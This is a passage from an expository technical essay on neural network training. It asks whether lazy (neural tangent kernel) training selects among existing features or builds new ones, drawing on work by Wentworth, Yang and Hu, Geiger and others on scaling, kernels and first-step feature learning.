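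Simon and colleagues show the effect by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the hidden units' weights grow and cluster around the directions of the three target units. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, but the loss still falls. The researchers compare the two cases to a material that keeps its internal structure when it stretches elastically under a small force, but deforms permanently under a larger one.

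### A matter of degree

Width m and output scale α affect how lazily a network trains through a single quantity, √m · α. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks of many widths to sort small pictures of clothes into two groups. Their networks already contained the factor 1/√m, and they multiplied the output by a further scale α, which they varied over 11 orders of magnitude. When they plotted the relative change in the kernel against √m · α, the curves for different widths coincided. A network 100 times as wide is thus about as lazy at one-tenth of the output scale. The kernel changed by about its own starting size when √m · α was near 1, and by gradually less as √m · α increased. As Karkada warns, an experimenter who widens a network and keeps α fixed therefore also makes it lazier, perhaps without meaning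 to.

Karkada explains why the boundary is nevertheless sharp in theory. If a training step changes the vector of a layer's m hidden outputs by a length of about m^r, the linearization's error relative to the change in output is about m^(2r−1). The exponent r, which Karkada calls richness, runs from 0 to 1/2. At a width of 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the relative error is 0.0001 for r = 0, 0.01 for r = 1/4 and 1 for r = 1/2. As m goes to infinity, this error vanishes for every r below 1/2, so infinitely wide networks are lazy unless r = 1/2.

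Whether a network stays lazy also depends on how long it trains. Geiger and colleagues found that even networks that later change their features behave linearly at first, for a time proportional to √m · α. A network that fits its data within that time stays lazy throughout training.

### Detecting laziness in a real network

The simplest measure is how far the weights move relative to their starting size, but it can mislead. In the regression on 1, x and x², the coefficients might go from all zeros to 1, 0 and 1, a large change, while the features stay the same. Conversely, if a ReLU unit's bend lies just beside a training example, a tiny weight change can switch the unit on for that example, and its tangent features there jump from zero. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* checks for such switches by measuring the share of ReLU units that are active for the same inputs before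 and after training. This measure misses changes in units that stay on.

Measuring the change in the kernel is closer to the definition. Geiger and colleagues divide the size of the change by the size of the starting kernel. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) treat each kernel's table as a list of numbers and use one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ignores overall size. In the one-weight model with α = 1 and a single example, the kernel doubles, so Geiger's measure gives 100%, while Fort's gives zero because each list is a single positive number and the angle between them is zero. A measure that ignores size is better for finding features that have taken a new form, but it can't show that the linearization is accurate.

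Measuring how much the weights or the kernel changed doesn't show what caused the change. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) trained a network on handwritten digits with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. After 200 passes through the data, the weights had shrunk almost to nothing and the kernel's similarity to its starting form had fallen from 1 to 0.20. Yet the network classified only 10.2% of its training images correctly, about what guessing would achieve. By either measure, this network would count as far from lazy, though it had learned practically nothing.

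The full kernel also takes a lot of computation, because it involves every weight. Nam and colleagues used a kernel that requires less, built only from the outputs of the last hidden layer. This kernel does not reflect some changes. For example, growth in an output weight enlarges the tangent features inside its unit but does not change the last hidden layer's outputs.

Another common measure is the alignment between the kernel and the target. For a list of answers y it is

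A = yᵀK y / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²)

where yᵀK y is the sum of K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · yᵢ · yⱼ over all pairs of examples, ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K, and ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared answers. It is high when examples with similar answers have similar tangent features. For the two-example kernel above, the answers (1, 1) give 0.95 and the answers (1, −1) give 0.32, in keeping with their different rates of learning. In the lazy limit, as Lavie and colleagues put it, performance on new data comes down to this kind of match between the target and the kernel's large eigenvalues.

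Alignment measures how well a kernel suits a task. A high value after training is no evidence that the features moved, because the starting kernel may already have suited the task. A rise in alignment during training is better evidence, since alignment stays constant if the kernel does, but the kernel can also change without raising alignment.

Accuracy is an even less reliable guide. Nam and colleagues gave a network images of digits in which the first ten pixels encoded the right answer during training and a random answer during testing. When they trained all the layers, the network relied on those pixels and did badly on the test. When they trained only the last layer, over fixed hidden features, it used the whole image and did better.

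They propose a different measure, based on whether the last hidden layer has been reduced to the few features that the output needs. It runs from 0, the richest, to 1. When they made training lazier by dividing the targets by 0.2, 2 and 20, their measure rose from 0.05 to 0.11 to 0.56, as it should. The last-layer kernel's similarity to its starting form showed no such trend, staying between 0.04 and 0.07. But values that low mean that the kernel had changed almost completely in all three networks, so none of them was lazy in the sense of keeping its features. The new measure ranks networks by how compact their final features are, which is informative but different from how much the features changed during training.

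The most direct test is to train both the network and its linearization and compare them, preferably output by output, since two different functions can have the same accuracy. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* reports that linearized image classifiers failed to fit even their training data, despite having more than enough weights, because many of their kernels' eigenvalues were very small. Part of an accuracy gap between a network and its linearization may therefore reflect slow training of the linearization.

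### Lazy from which starting point

A linearization can start from any point in training. Fort and colleagues trained ResNet20, a 20-layer image classifier, normally for some time, then linearized it and trained the linearization. When they linearized after three or four passes through the data, the final error was at most a third of what it was when they linearized at the random start. When they linearized after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 passes, the linearization did about as well as the fully trained network.

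The kernel likewise changed very fast for the first two or three passes, then settled to a slow, steady rate of change that never reached zero. Tiny learning rates did not make the early phase lazy. Even at the lowest learning rate that let it converge, the real network outperformed its linearization during those passes when both started from the same point. After those passes, the advantage disappeared.

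Geiger and colleagues report that kernel regression with a trained network's final kernel generalised about as well as the network itself, even when the network had changed its features during training.

In the later part of Fort and colleagues' runs, reweighting tangent features could do most of the remaining learning, but earlier passes had already changed those features. A run can therefore be nearly lazy when measured from its thirtieth pass, even though it is far from lazy when measured from its random starting weights. The question of whether training is lazy arises again when a pretrained language model is trained further.

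## Whether lazy training is a selection process

In lazy training, the tangent features exist before the network is trained on any data, and training changes only how much each one contributes. That sounds like selection from an existing set, and John Wentworth argued for roughly this reading in *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis* (2021).

### Functions as lottery tickets

In the original lottery ticket experiments, the tickets were subnetworks. Wentworth proposed treating functions in the tangent space as tickets instead. Putting any list of weight changes Δθ into the linearization gives a function of the input, and the tangent space at the starting weights θ₀ is the set of all such functions. On this view, the random draw of θ₀ determines which tickets exist. Training eliminates those that don't match the data and, in effect, picks one of the rest at random.

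*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post reviewing the subject, objected that it was unclear how a tangent space divides into tickets. A commenter replied that subnetworks no longer matter and that every value of Δθ gives one ticket. The commenter added that in the various lottery ticket ideas, a set of models exists at the start, and training raises the weight of one and lowers the weight of the others instead of building a model piece by piece. Another example the commenter gave was Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that begins with every possible computer program and favours those that predict the data.

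Solomonoff induction would pass all four tests for selection. Its programs exist beforehand and never change, each gains or loses weight because of its predictions, and a program can gain share only if others lose it. A lazy network, however, doesn't keep a list of functions with a weight for each. It computes one function at a time, and training gradually moves it from the initial function to the final one. The network never computes most of the tickets, so training doesn't test and reject them.

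Lazy training can still give the same result as a selection process. Jacot and colleagues showed that averaging the trained function over many random draws of the starting weights gives the most probable function under a certain bell-shaped prior, given the data. A statistician who had weighed every function could reach the same answer. But this agreement doesn't show that the network weighed them, just as an antibody's good fit doesn't show how the body made it. Once the starting weights are set, the choice among functions that fit the data isn't random either, at least for plain gradient descent on squared error, which goes to the fit that requires the least change in the weights. The randomness comes from the draw of starting weights, and the trained functions from different draws agree at the training examples.

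Wentworth also relied on evidence, partly from Chris Mingard and colleagues, that the linear approximation works well for real networks. That premise now looks weaker. Göring, London and colleagues, including Mingard, report in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that neural networks sometimes outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude because they learn features. The proposal should therefore be judged as an account of networks that are actually lazy.

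### Whether the dog detector was already there

A reader commenting on Wentworth's post argued that if training stays in the tangent space, gradient descent can find a dog detector only if some weighted combination of neurons in a layer already detects dogs. Since networks do learn to recognise dogs, the reader concluded, the detector must have been there from the start. Wentworth replied that this was close but not quite right, because there must instead be a weight whose tangent feature acts as a dog detector, and the tangent features come from every layer.

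Even the corrected version requires too much. Training adds tangent features together, so no single feature has to detect dogs. Wentworth's own definition of a ticket requires only that some sum of them detects dogs.

But if sums of tangent features count as part of the pool, the pool also contains much more. Jacot and colleagues proved that for inputs of equal length and most common nonlinearities, the infinitely wide network's kernel has only positive eigenvalues, so some combination of tangent features fits any set of answers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label a thousand different photographs "dog" or "not dog", and the tangent space has a function for every one of them. The dog detector was present in the same sense as a detector for any other subset of the photographs. Wentworth's own objection to counting every circuit that deleting connections could produce therefore seems to apply to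 the tangent space too.

Wentworth's view gets some support from the fact that the sums are not all equally easy to reach. Fitting patterns with large kernel eigenvalues takes much less movement of the weights than fitting patterns with small ones. The starting weights therefore rank functions in advance by how far the weights must move to reach them, and this ranking explains much about which fit the network finds. But a function can have a place in the ranking without already existing in the network.

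### Tangent features under the four tests

Individual tangent features are better candidates for selection than whole functions, because the untrained network already has them. They also stay unchanged in the lazy limit, so they pass the first two tests.

They also pass the third, if growth counts as well as survival. When the loss is half the squared error, the coefficient of feature p (the distance its weight has moved) changes at the rate −Σᵢ gₚ(xᵢ) · eᵢ. The better a feature matches the remaining errors, the faster its coefficient grows, and if a feature is unrelated to the errors, its coefficient doesn't change.

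Yet training doesn't eliminate any features. Suppose there is one training example, its answer is 1, and the network's starting output is 0. If two tangent features both have the value 1 on that example, their coefficients start at zero, receive identical updates and finish at 0.5 each. If the features' values are 2 and 1 instead, the coefficients finish at 0.4 and 0.2, so the features supply 0.8 and 0.2 of the output. The stronger feature's coefficient is twice the weaker one's from the first step to the last.

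Natural selection would produce a different result for the two features, because it multiplies what is already there. If both coefficients started at 0.0001 and each also grew in proportion to its own size, the stronger feature would eventually supply over 99% of the output. The lasso, a standard statistical method for choosing variables, penalises the absolute sizes of the coefficients. Among exact fits, it would select coefficients of 0.5 and 0. Lazy training in effect penalises the squared changes in the coefficients, which favours spreading the fit across every feature that can help.

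In a very wide network the features are also replaceable, since another random draw gives almost the same kernel. That alone doesn't rule out selection. A breeder with a large enough herd can predict a trait's average in the next generation from its spread in this one, without knowing about any particular cow. But the breeder still needs cows, whereas kernel regression can compute the infinitely wide network's average predictions from a formula, without drawing any features.

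### Whether the features compete

In the example with values 2 and 1, the features appear to compete. The weaker feature would have supplied the whole output if it had been alone. The stronger feature cut its contribution from 1 to 0.2, because both respond to the same error and the stronger one removed most of it.

But we can describe the same training without any competition. If the coefficients are c₁ and c₂, we can track 2c₁ + c₂ and c₁ − 2c₂ instead. The first goes from 0 to 1, the second stays at 0, and neither affects the other. The kernel's eigenvectors provide combinations that don't affect each other for any number of examples. As Lavie and colleagues note, a table comparing examples and a table comparing features are equivalent descriptions of a linear model. We have some reason to prefer the individual features, because the random draw produces them separately, whereas the eigenvectors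 also depend on the training inputs. Still, the competition disappears when we change coordinates, so it is weak evidence for selection.

The loss also matters, because the eigenvectors are learned independently only under squared error. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, where an example's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the right class. With two classes, the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the output is 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the margin by which the output favours the right class. It falls from 0.5 at z = 0 to about 0.018 at z = 4. If one feature quickly makes the network confident, very little gradient remains for learning the others.

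*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. The researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, trained a standard network on them and tested it on unaltered photographs. The network had learned brightness but not finer features such as whiskers. Nothing suggests that this network was especially lazy, but *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses the effect for lazy networks. It defines starvation as occurring when strengthening one feature lowers the trained network's response to another. Its features are orthogonal directions, which would not interact under squared error. The case for saying that features compete is therefore stronger for lazy classifiers than for lazy regressions.

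### Small changes in many hidden units

All this concerns tangent features. Hidden features give a different result, even for a single training step. In the earlier step on one ReLU unit, reweighting supplied 99% of the rise in output measured in tangent features, but only 9% measured in hidden features. "Reweighting" the tangent features of a and b means changing a and b, which changes the unit's bent line.

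The disagreement persists in a wide network, even though no hidden feature changes much. In the earlier example with 10,000 units, the tiny changes in the hidden features together contribute about as much to the output as the changes in the output weights. Only the interaction between the two kinds of change becomes small.

The share due to hidden features grows with depth. Jacot and colleagues' formula for the limiting kernel implies that, in a ReLU network without constant terms, every layer of weights contributes equally to an input's kernel value with itself. So the last layer of weights supplies half of that value in a network with one hidden layer, and a tenth in a network with ten layers of weights. If an infinitely wide ten-layer network trains on a single example, nine-tenths of its improvement on that example comes from changes in the last hidden layer's outputs, although each unit's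 change is vanishingly small.

So lazy training only reweights the tangent features, but it does more than reweight the hidden units. This doesn't mean that the units have learned to detect anything new. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features*, a post from April 2021, uses this point against lazy theories of real networks. ("GP" stands for Gaussian process, a related description of infinitely wide networks.) The post argues that anything like a car detector would have to exist among the units at the start, which is very unlikely. It also gives an argument from transfer learning.

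Wentworth doubted this, because interpretability researchers often study combinations of units, and combinations might change even if single units don't. The author conceded that if we weight each unit by its effect on the output, the combination changes about as much as the output does. The author held that almost all other combinations barely change, and suspected, but had no proof, that none of them change appreciably.

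The concession matters here because a direction in a layer also counts as a hidden feature. A lazy network that learned to recognise dogs would have a new dog direction in its last hidden layer. But that direction is only the network's answer, one layer before the output, rather than a part the network used to compute the answer, such as a snout detector.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, go further and argue that features in lazy networks evolve meaningfully. They trained ReLU networks on text and measured how far the whole last hidden layer moved. The distance was 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000, while the largest change in any one unit averaged only 0.10 and 0.14. They also prove that the inner product of the layer's outputs for two inputs, which measures how similarly the layer treats them, changes during training.

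Those distances need to be compared with the size of the layer's output. Karkada calculates that the length of a lazy layer's output grows as the square root of the width, while its change stays about the same size. The change is then on the order of one part in a hundred at a width of 10,000 and one in a thousand at a width of a million. The fractional change in the inner products also approaches zero as the width grows, even if they are never exactly constant. St-Arnaud and colleagues also say they keep the last hidden layer finite while the others grow without limit, so their claim isn't about the usual limit. Their experiment may not have been close to the usual limit either, since the largest single-unit change rose with width when it should have fallen.

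Yang and Hu found in an earlier experiment that the infinitely wide lazy network's word features were useless for solving analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues have a fair point about that result, because the analysis used one hidden layer and gave each word an input that had nothing in common with any other word's. With a second hidden layer and ReLU units, different words start with correlated features. But by St-Arnaud and colleagues' formula, the correlation is the same for every pair of different words, about 0.32 in the second hidden layer. "Cat" therefore starts no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday", and any difference would have to come from training.

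### Approximating any function

Whether a network's features change during training depends on its width and output scale. Another defence of lazy networks is that they don't need to learn features, because their initial ones can already approximate any function. This is broadly right about what they can approximate for inputs of a fixed size, but it doesn't explain why the features stay fixed, since a network can start with equally universal features and still change them.

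A network that can approximate a function may still need many examples to learn it. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies networks that judge whether two inputs are the same. A network that learns features can form units with opposite weights for the two inputs, so that the inputs cancel when they match. A lazy network cannot form such units. It can still succeed without them by exploiting statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs, but it then needs a lot of data and is very sensitive to the size of the inputs.

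### Fitting

Tangent features come close enough to passing the four tests that calling lazy training selection among them is defensible. But selection would then explain only the coefficients, not how the network detects dogs. In Sober's classroom, the class reads at third-grade level because each child admitted already did. In a lazy network, perhaps no tangent feature responds to dogs in particular, and the network may subtract many of them to cancel unwanted responses. In that case, only the sum can recognise dogs. If this counts as selection, then so does fitting a parabola through three points, and Crick would be right to complain that the word had become empty.

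"Construction" describes lazy training no better than "selection" does. Training produces a new weighted sum of tangent features, guided by the data, but the features keep their form, as does nearly everything in the hidden layers. "Fitting" is more accurate for most lazy training. "Selection" would suit a lazy network in which one tangent feature already matched the target well and ended up with most of the weight. A large output scale can make even a narrow network lazy, so this might happen with something as simple as an edge detector.

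Whether we call lazy training selection or construction affects where we should look for an explanation. If it is selection, we should look at the particular random draw, but in a wide lazy network another draw would have done nearly as well. The intermediate stages of training, where we would look if it were construction, also matter little, at least for squared error, because the starting function, the kernel and the data determine the end point. Wentworth pointed out that the whole run is equivalent to a single step of Newton's method, which solves a set of linear equations at once, so no stage is needed to make a later one possible. To explain why a lazy network classifies a new photograph as a dog, we would look at which training photographs its kernel treats as similar and how people had labelled them.

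## How feature learning builds new representations

A lazy network fits its data with a new weighted sum of the features it had at initialization. Features change only when the hidden units' weights move far enough to alter what those units respond to. Theorists know fairly well when this happens and, in simple cases, which direction the weights move.

### Why a small output scale makes weights move

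In the one-weight model f = α(w² − 1), w only had to rise from 1 to 1.005 to reach the solution when the output scale α was 100. It has to rise to √11, or about 3.3, when α = 0.1, and to about 10 when α = 0.01. At a smaller scale, each change in w changes the output less, so w has to move further to reach the same output. The linearization is inaccurate over these distances. At α = 0.1, it puts the solution at w = 6, where the model's actual output is 3.5 instead of 1.

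The weight in this model can only make its tangent feature larger or smaller. In a unit with many input weights, the list of weights w can also change direction. A ReLU unit without a constant term computes max(0, w·x), and the direction of w determines which inputs switch it on. We can measure how far w has turned by the cosine similarity between its earlier and later values, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. When w turns, the unit responds to different inputs, so its hidden feature takes a new form.

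### Mean-field scaling and μP

Dividing the sum over m hidden units by m instead of √m makes the output scale shrink as the network widens. The gradients also shrink, so the learning rate has to be m times larger to keep training at the same pace. For one hidden layer of 10,000 units, ignoring constant factors, the two choices compare as follows.

| | Dividing by √m | Dividing by m |
|---|---|---|
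| Size of the starting output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Resulting change in output, per weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total change in output | 1 | 1 |

On the right, each weight has to move by about its own starting size, whatever the width.

Theorists call the 1/m choice mean-field scaling. Each unit's update depends on the other units only through the network's output, which is an average over all of them. In the limit of infinite width, one can therefore track how the distribution of units changes instead of following each unit. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* shows that 1/m is the critical scaling for such networks, because dividing by anything that grows more slowly than m makes training lazy as the width increases.

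In deeper networks, a layer between two hidden layers has m × m weights. If these start too small, the signal shrinks toward zero before it reaches the output. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, worked out the maximal update parametrization (μP), which sets the initial weight size and learning rate for every layer. Middle-layer weights start at about 1/√m in size, as usual, but output weights start at about 1/m. The learning rate is proportional to m for the first layer, independent of m for the middle layers and proportional to 1/m for the output layer. With one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

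In a middle layer of width 10,000, a weight then starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001, or 1%, in one step. The 10,000 starting weights leading into a unit have random signs relative to the incoming values, so their contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is about 0.01 × 100 = 1. As Karkada derives, a gradient step aligns the weight changes with the incoming values, so they add up to 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 instead of cancelling. The unit's input therefore changes by as much as its starting size, even though the network would look lazy to anyone who checked only individual weights.

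"Maximal" means that every layer changes as much as it can without the hidden values or the output growing with width. Yang and Hu found that under the usual default initialization, the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/m to prevent this growth, which makes the network lazy in the infinite-width limit. When they tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers on classifying small photographs, the highest usable learning rate fell as 1/m under the default rules and stayed constant under μP, as predicted.

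### The dichotomy theorem

Yang and Hu considered every scheme that sets each layer's multiplier, the spread of its starting weights and the overall learning rate as powers of the network's width. They proved that in the limit of infinite width, any stable and nontrivial scheme of this kind either allows feature learning or makes the network train as a kernel method, but not both.

A scheme is stable if the hidden values start at a size that doesn't depend on width and neither they nor the output grow with width during training. It is nontrivial if training changes the network's output at all. It admits feature learning if the last hidden layer's outputs change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows, for at least one choice of training data, number of steps and input. It trains as a kernel method if one fixed kernel determines how every step changes the output, whatever the data.

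The proof also assumes a fully connected network, stochastic gradient descent (which uses one or a few examples per step) and either the tanh nonlinearity or a smooth approximation to ReLU. The number of steps must stay fixed as the width grows. If it grows too, the result may not hold. Yang and Hu mention a toy model that leaves the kernel regime after a time proportional to the logarithm of its width.

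Suppose the typical change in a last-layer hidden output scales as m^(−s). Stability requires s ≥ 0. By the theorem, s = 0 gives feature learning and any s > 0 gives a kernel method. A corollary is that every scheme with s = 0 has a starting output of zero in the limit, as in the right-hand column of the table.

One of the theorem's conditions is that the network has a nonlinearity. If a network with one hidden layer lacks one and only its first layer is trained, its output is linear in the trained weights, so its tangent features cannot change and it is exactly a kernel method. Its hidden units still change under mean-field scaling, so it learns features in the hidden sense but not in the tangent sense. The theorem shows, in effect, that a network with a nonlinearity normally learns features in both senses or in neither.

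The theorem concerns only how much features change. Doubling every output of the last hidden layer would meet the definition of feature learning. To find out whether training builds features, we need to know which direction the weights move.

### Finite networks and unequal layers

Finite-width networks range continuously from lazy to rich. For s = 1/4, hidden outputs change by about 10% of their size with 10,000 units and still by 3% with a million. This case counts as lazy only because the percentage approaches zero as width grows, and no real network is wide enough for that limit to determine whether it is lazy. In theory, the default initialization makes training unstable in very wide networks if the learning rate stays fixed, but Karkada found training stable at moderate widths and learning rates and suggests that such networks may behave much like μP ones.

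The relative size of the layers matters, as well as the overall output scale. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a very small model, f(x) = a(w·x), with one output weight a and a list of input weights w. If both layers have the same learning rate and the steps are very small, a² − ‖w‖² (where ‖w‖ is the length of w) stays constant during training, so the starting weights determine which layer is larger throughout.

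Suppose that a target requires the product a·w to be a particular vector of length 1, and that a starts at 10 and w starts with length 0.1 in a random direction. The conserved quantity, a² − ‖w‖², is 99.99, so a network that fits the target must end with a = 10 and ‖w‖ = 0.1 again. Only the direction of w has changed, and it now points along the target. For standardised inputs, the kernel has a part of size 100, from a², that is the same at the end as at the start, and a part no larger than 0.01, from products of entries of w. Training is therefore lazy as measured by the kernel, although the hidden unit's feature has changed completely. If a and ‖w‖ both start at 0.1 instead, both end at 1, and the kernel also grows about a hundredfold.

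A large output layer has a different effect with ReLU units, because when a unit's weight vector rotates, the unit also switches on for different inputs, which changes the tangent features. Kunin and colleagues trained wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one, keeping the overall scale small. The hidden units aligned closely with those of the narrow network when the imbalance made the first layer learn faster, but did not align at all when it made the last layer learn faster. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) derived exact solutions for the training of two-layer linear networks with many units. They also found that changing the balance between layers can move a network between the lazy and rich regimes at the same overall scale.

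### The first gradient step

For a network with one hidden layer, we can calculate which way the units turn at first. Let

f(x) = (1/m) · Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x)

where each output weight aⱼ is 1 or −1. Suppose that the units start in pairs that cancel, so that the starting output is zero and the error on each example is just minus the right answer yᵢ. With half the average squared error over n examples as the loss, and a learning rate of ηm, the first step changes the input weights of unit j by

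Δwⱼ = η · aⱼ · (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · sⱼ(xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here sⱼ(xᵢ) is 1 if the unit is on for example i and 0 if it is off. A random unit is on for about half of the examples. If we replace sⱼ by its average of 1/2, the step becomes

Δwⱼ ≈ (η/2) · aⱼ · u, where u = (1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · xᵢ

The list u contains the correlation of each input coordinate with the target and is the same for every unit. All the units therefore shift along the same line, towards u if their output weights are positive and away from it otherwise.

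Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers from a standard bell curve and the right answer is the first number. With unlimited data, u then has 1 as its first entry and 0 everywhere else. (For this target, replacing sⱼ by 1/2 is exact, because an input and its negative contribute equally to the sum and each unit is on for just one of them.) A typical unit starts almost perpendicular to u. If its weights have length 1 and the step moves them by 1, the size of its cosine similarity with u rises from about 0 to 0.71. A step of length 3 gives 0.95, and one of length 10 gives 0.995. The units form two groups, one responding to positive values of the first coordinate and the other to negative values. Since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x, the two groups together compute the target.

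Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, proved a general version for smooth nonlinearities. When the width, the number of examples and the number of input coordinates grow in proportion, the first step on the hidden weights is almost entirely a shift along one direction that partly aligns with the linear part of the target. They held the output weights fixed during this step. At a modest learning rate, each unit barely moves, but the shift is visible in the weights as a whole. A learning rate larger by a factor of √m, which matches μP, changes each hidden output by about its starting size.

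Some targets have no linear part. If the right answer is the square of the first coordinate minus 1, positive and negative values cancel and u is zero. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, analysed this case by removing the linear part of the target before training. The main term of the step is then proportional to

aⱼ · H wⱼ

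where H is the table of the target's average second derivatives. In the example, H wⱼ is twice the unit's own first weight, placed in the first coordinate, with zeros elsewhere. The step still points along the right line, but its size now depends on where the unit started. A unit with a first weight of 0.06 moves twice as far as one with 0.03, and a unit with exactly zero doesn't move along this line at all.

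Damian and colleagues chose the weight decay so that this step also erased the starting weights. If the target depends on a single direction, each unit's weight vector then points almost exactly along that direction or opposite to it. If the target depends on several directions, each unit's weight vector becomes a mixture of them that depends on the unit's random starting weights.

### Whether the direction was there before

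The network in the example needs units that point along the first coordinate. Even a wide network is unlikely to start with any by chance when the input has many dimensions. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a given one averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. A standard estimate for the best match among m random units is √(2 · ln m / d). For 10,000 units this gives 0.14, slightly above the true average of 0.12 or 0.13, so even the closest unit is more than 80 degrees away from the direction the network needs.

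Adding units hardly helps, because the estimate grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The network would need roughly 10⁶⁴ units before we could expect one with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and more than 10³⁶⁰ for 0.9. Training, by contrast, can give thousands of units a similarity close to 1 in a few steps, or in a single step with enough data.

Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, measured this directly. They labelled 30,000 points in 100 dimensions with a decision tree, which assigns labels by testing which side of flat boundaries a point lies on, 15 boundaries in all. They then trained a network of 80 units, each of which switches on or off at its own flat boundary. Before training, the cosine similarity between each tree boundary and its closest match in the network was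 between 0.18 and 0.32 (converted from the distances they report). After training, it was at least 0.995 for every tree boundary. The network was a special design, between a linear and a ReLU network, that makes boundaries easy to list. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to other networks, but they are what the calculation for random directions would lead us to expect.

The best-known picture of feature learning is less conclusive. In the experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the 200 units of a student network turn toward the directions of its teacher's three units when the output multiplier is small. But the inputs have only two dimensions, and 200 random directions on a circle are less than two degrees apart on average, so some student unit probably pointed within about a degree of each teacher unit before training. The units do turn, which rules out pure selection,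 but they turn toward directions that other units probably already had at the start.

Ba and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 512 dimensions, with about 5,000 student units and two teacher units. At the start, the best match between a student unit and a teacher unit would have been below 0.2. Under mean-field scaling, the student units moved away from their starting points and lined up with the teacher, while under the usual lazy scaling they stayed near them. This is much better evidence than the earlier experiment that the directions were new.

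### Units that compare two inputs

A feature can also be a relation between weights. In the same-different task of *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, the two inputs are lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. Each hidden unit has one set of weights for z₁ and another for z₂, and the architecture does not link the two sets.

Four units are enough for a rough solution. Two of them have equal weights v for both lists, one with v and one with −v, and together they compute |v·(z₁ + z₂)|. The other two have opposite weights for the two lists and compute |v·(z₁ − z₂)|. The output is

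f = |v·(z₁ + z₂)| − ρ · |v·(z₁ − z₂)|

where ρ is a positive number, and a positive output means "same". If the lists are identical, the second term vanishes and the answer is always right. If they are different random lists, both terms are typically of similar size, so ρ has to be large. The chance of a correct "different" is (2/π) · arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1 and 94% for ρ = 10.

Networks trained in the rich regime developed this arrangement on their own. Units with positive output weights ended with nearly parallel weights for the two lists, while units with negative output weights ended with nearly opposite ones. The negative output weights were generally larger in magnitude. Lazy networks showed this pattern only weakly. The paper also proves that parallel and opposite weights are optimal in a certain sense, but only for units that square their input and have fixed output weights.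 For ReLU networks, the evidence comes from simulations, including some on images.

The calculation for random directions also applies to the match between a unit's two sets of weights. If each set has 1,000 numbers, the best of 10,000 random units would have a cosine similarity of about 0.13 between its two sets. This match is a weaker requirement than matching a given direction, because no particular v is needed, but none of the initial units comes close to meeting it.

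### Construction at one level

When hidden units turn towards directions that no unit had at the start, they fail the first two tests for selection, because the features did not exist beforehand and the units changed form. The formula for the step includes the right answers, so the data determined the direction of the change. In high-dimensional networks like these, feature learning therefore builds features rather than selecting them.

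The other two tests give the same result, at least for the first step. The network's output starts at zero, so no unit affects another unit's update, and the units do not compete. When the target has a linear part, the units also move by about the same amount regardless of how well they initially matched it. If the target has no linear part, some units get a head start, which leaves more room for competition later in training.

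One could object that this is also just fitting. A plain linear regression started from zero would take its first step along u too, and each hidden unit seems to undergo a similar regression, which changes the weights on existing input coordinates. If a new sum of tangent features in a lazy network is only fitting, it may seem inconsistent to call a new sum of input coordinates construction.

The reply is correct about the input coordinates, which the unit only reweights. As with Garson's two neurons, the description depends on which items we choose. But a ReLU unit applies its nonlinearity after forming the sum, and the result is generally not a reweighting of the network's earlier hidden features. The new sum in a lazy network was the network's answer, whereas here it is a part that the network uses to compute its answer and could use to compute others. Damian and colleagues tested this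 by training a network on one function of a hidden direction, then retraining only the output weights on a different function of the same direction. With enough initial training, learning the second function took far fewer examples than learning it from scratch would have.

Width poses a more serious problem for the claim that training builds features. If the number of input coordinates stays fixed while the width goes to infinity, the random starting units eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible direction. Mean-field theory is often simplest in that limit, and Chizat and Bach's proof that training there finds the best possible fit requires sufficiently diverse starting weights. An infinitely wide network therefore learns features even though its initial pool already had a close match for each of them. Its units still change direction, so the network isn't selecting features,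 but it isn't fully constructing them either. The case for construction depends on real networks having far fewer units than they would need to cover a high-dimensional space. Given the figure of 10⁶⁴, that is probably a safe assumption for data like photographs.

Training is also limited in what it can construct. However far a first-layer ReLU unit turns, its output stays flat on one side of a boundary and sloped on the other, so anything more complicated has to come from combining units. The starting weights also affect what training builds. The sign of a unit's output weight determines whether it first turns towards u or away from it, and a unit that is off for every training example receives no updates. In Kunin and colleagues' small model, w stays in the plane that contains its starting direction and the target's.

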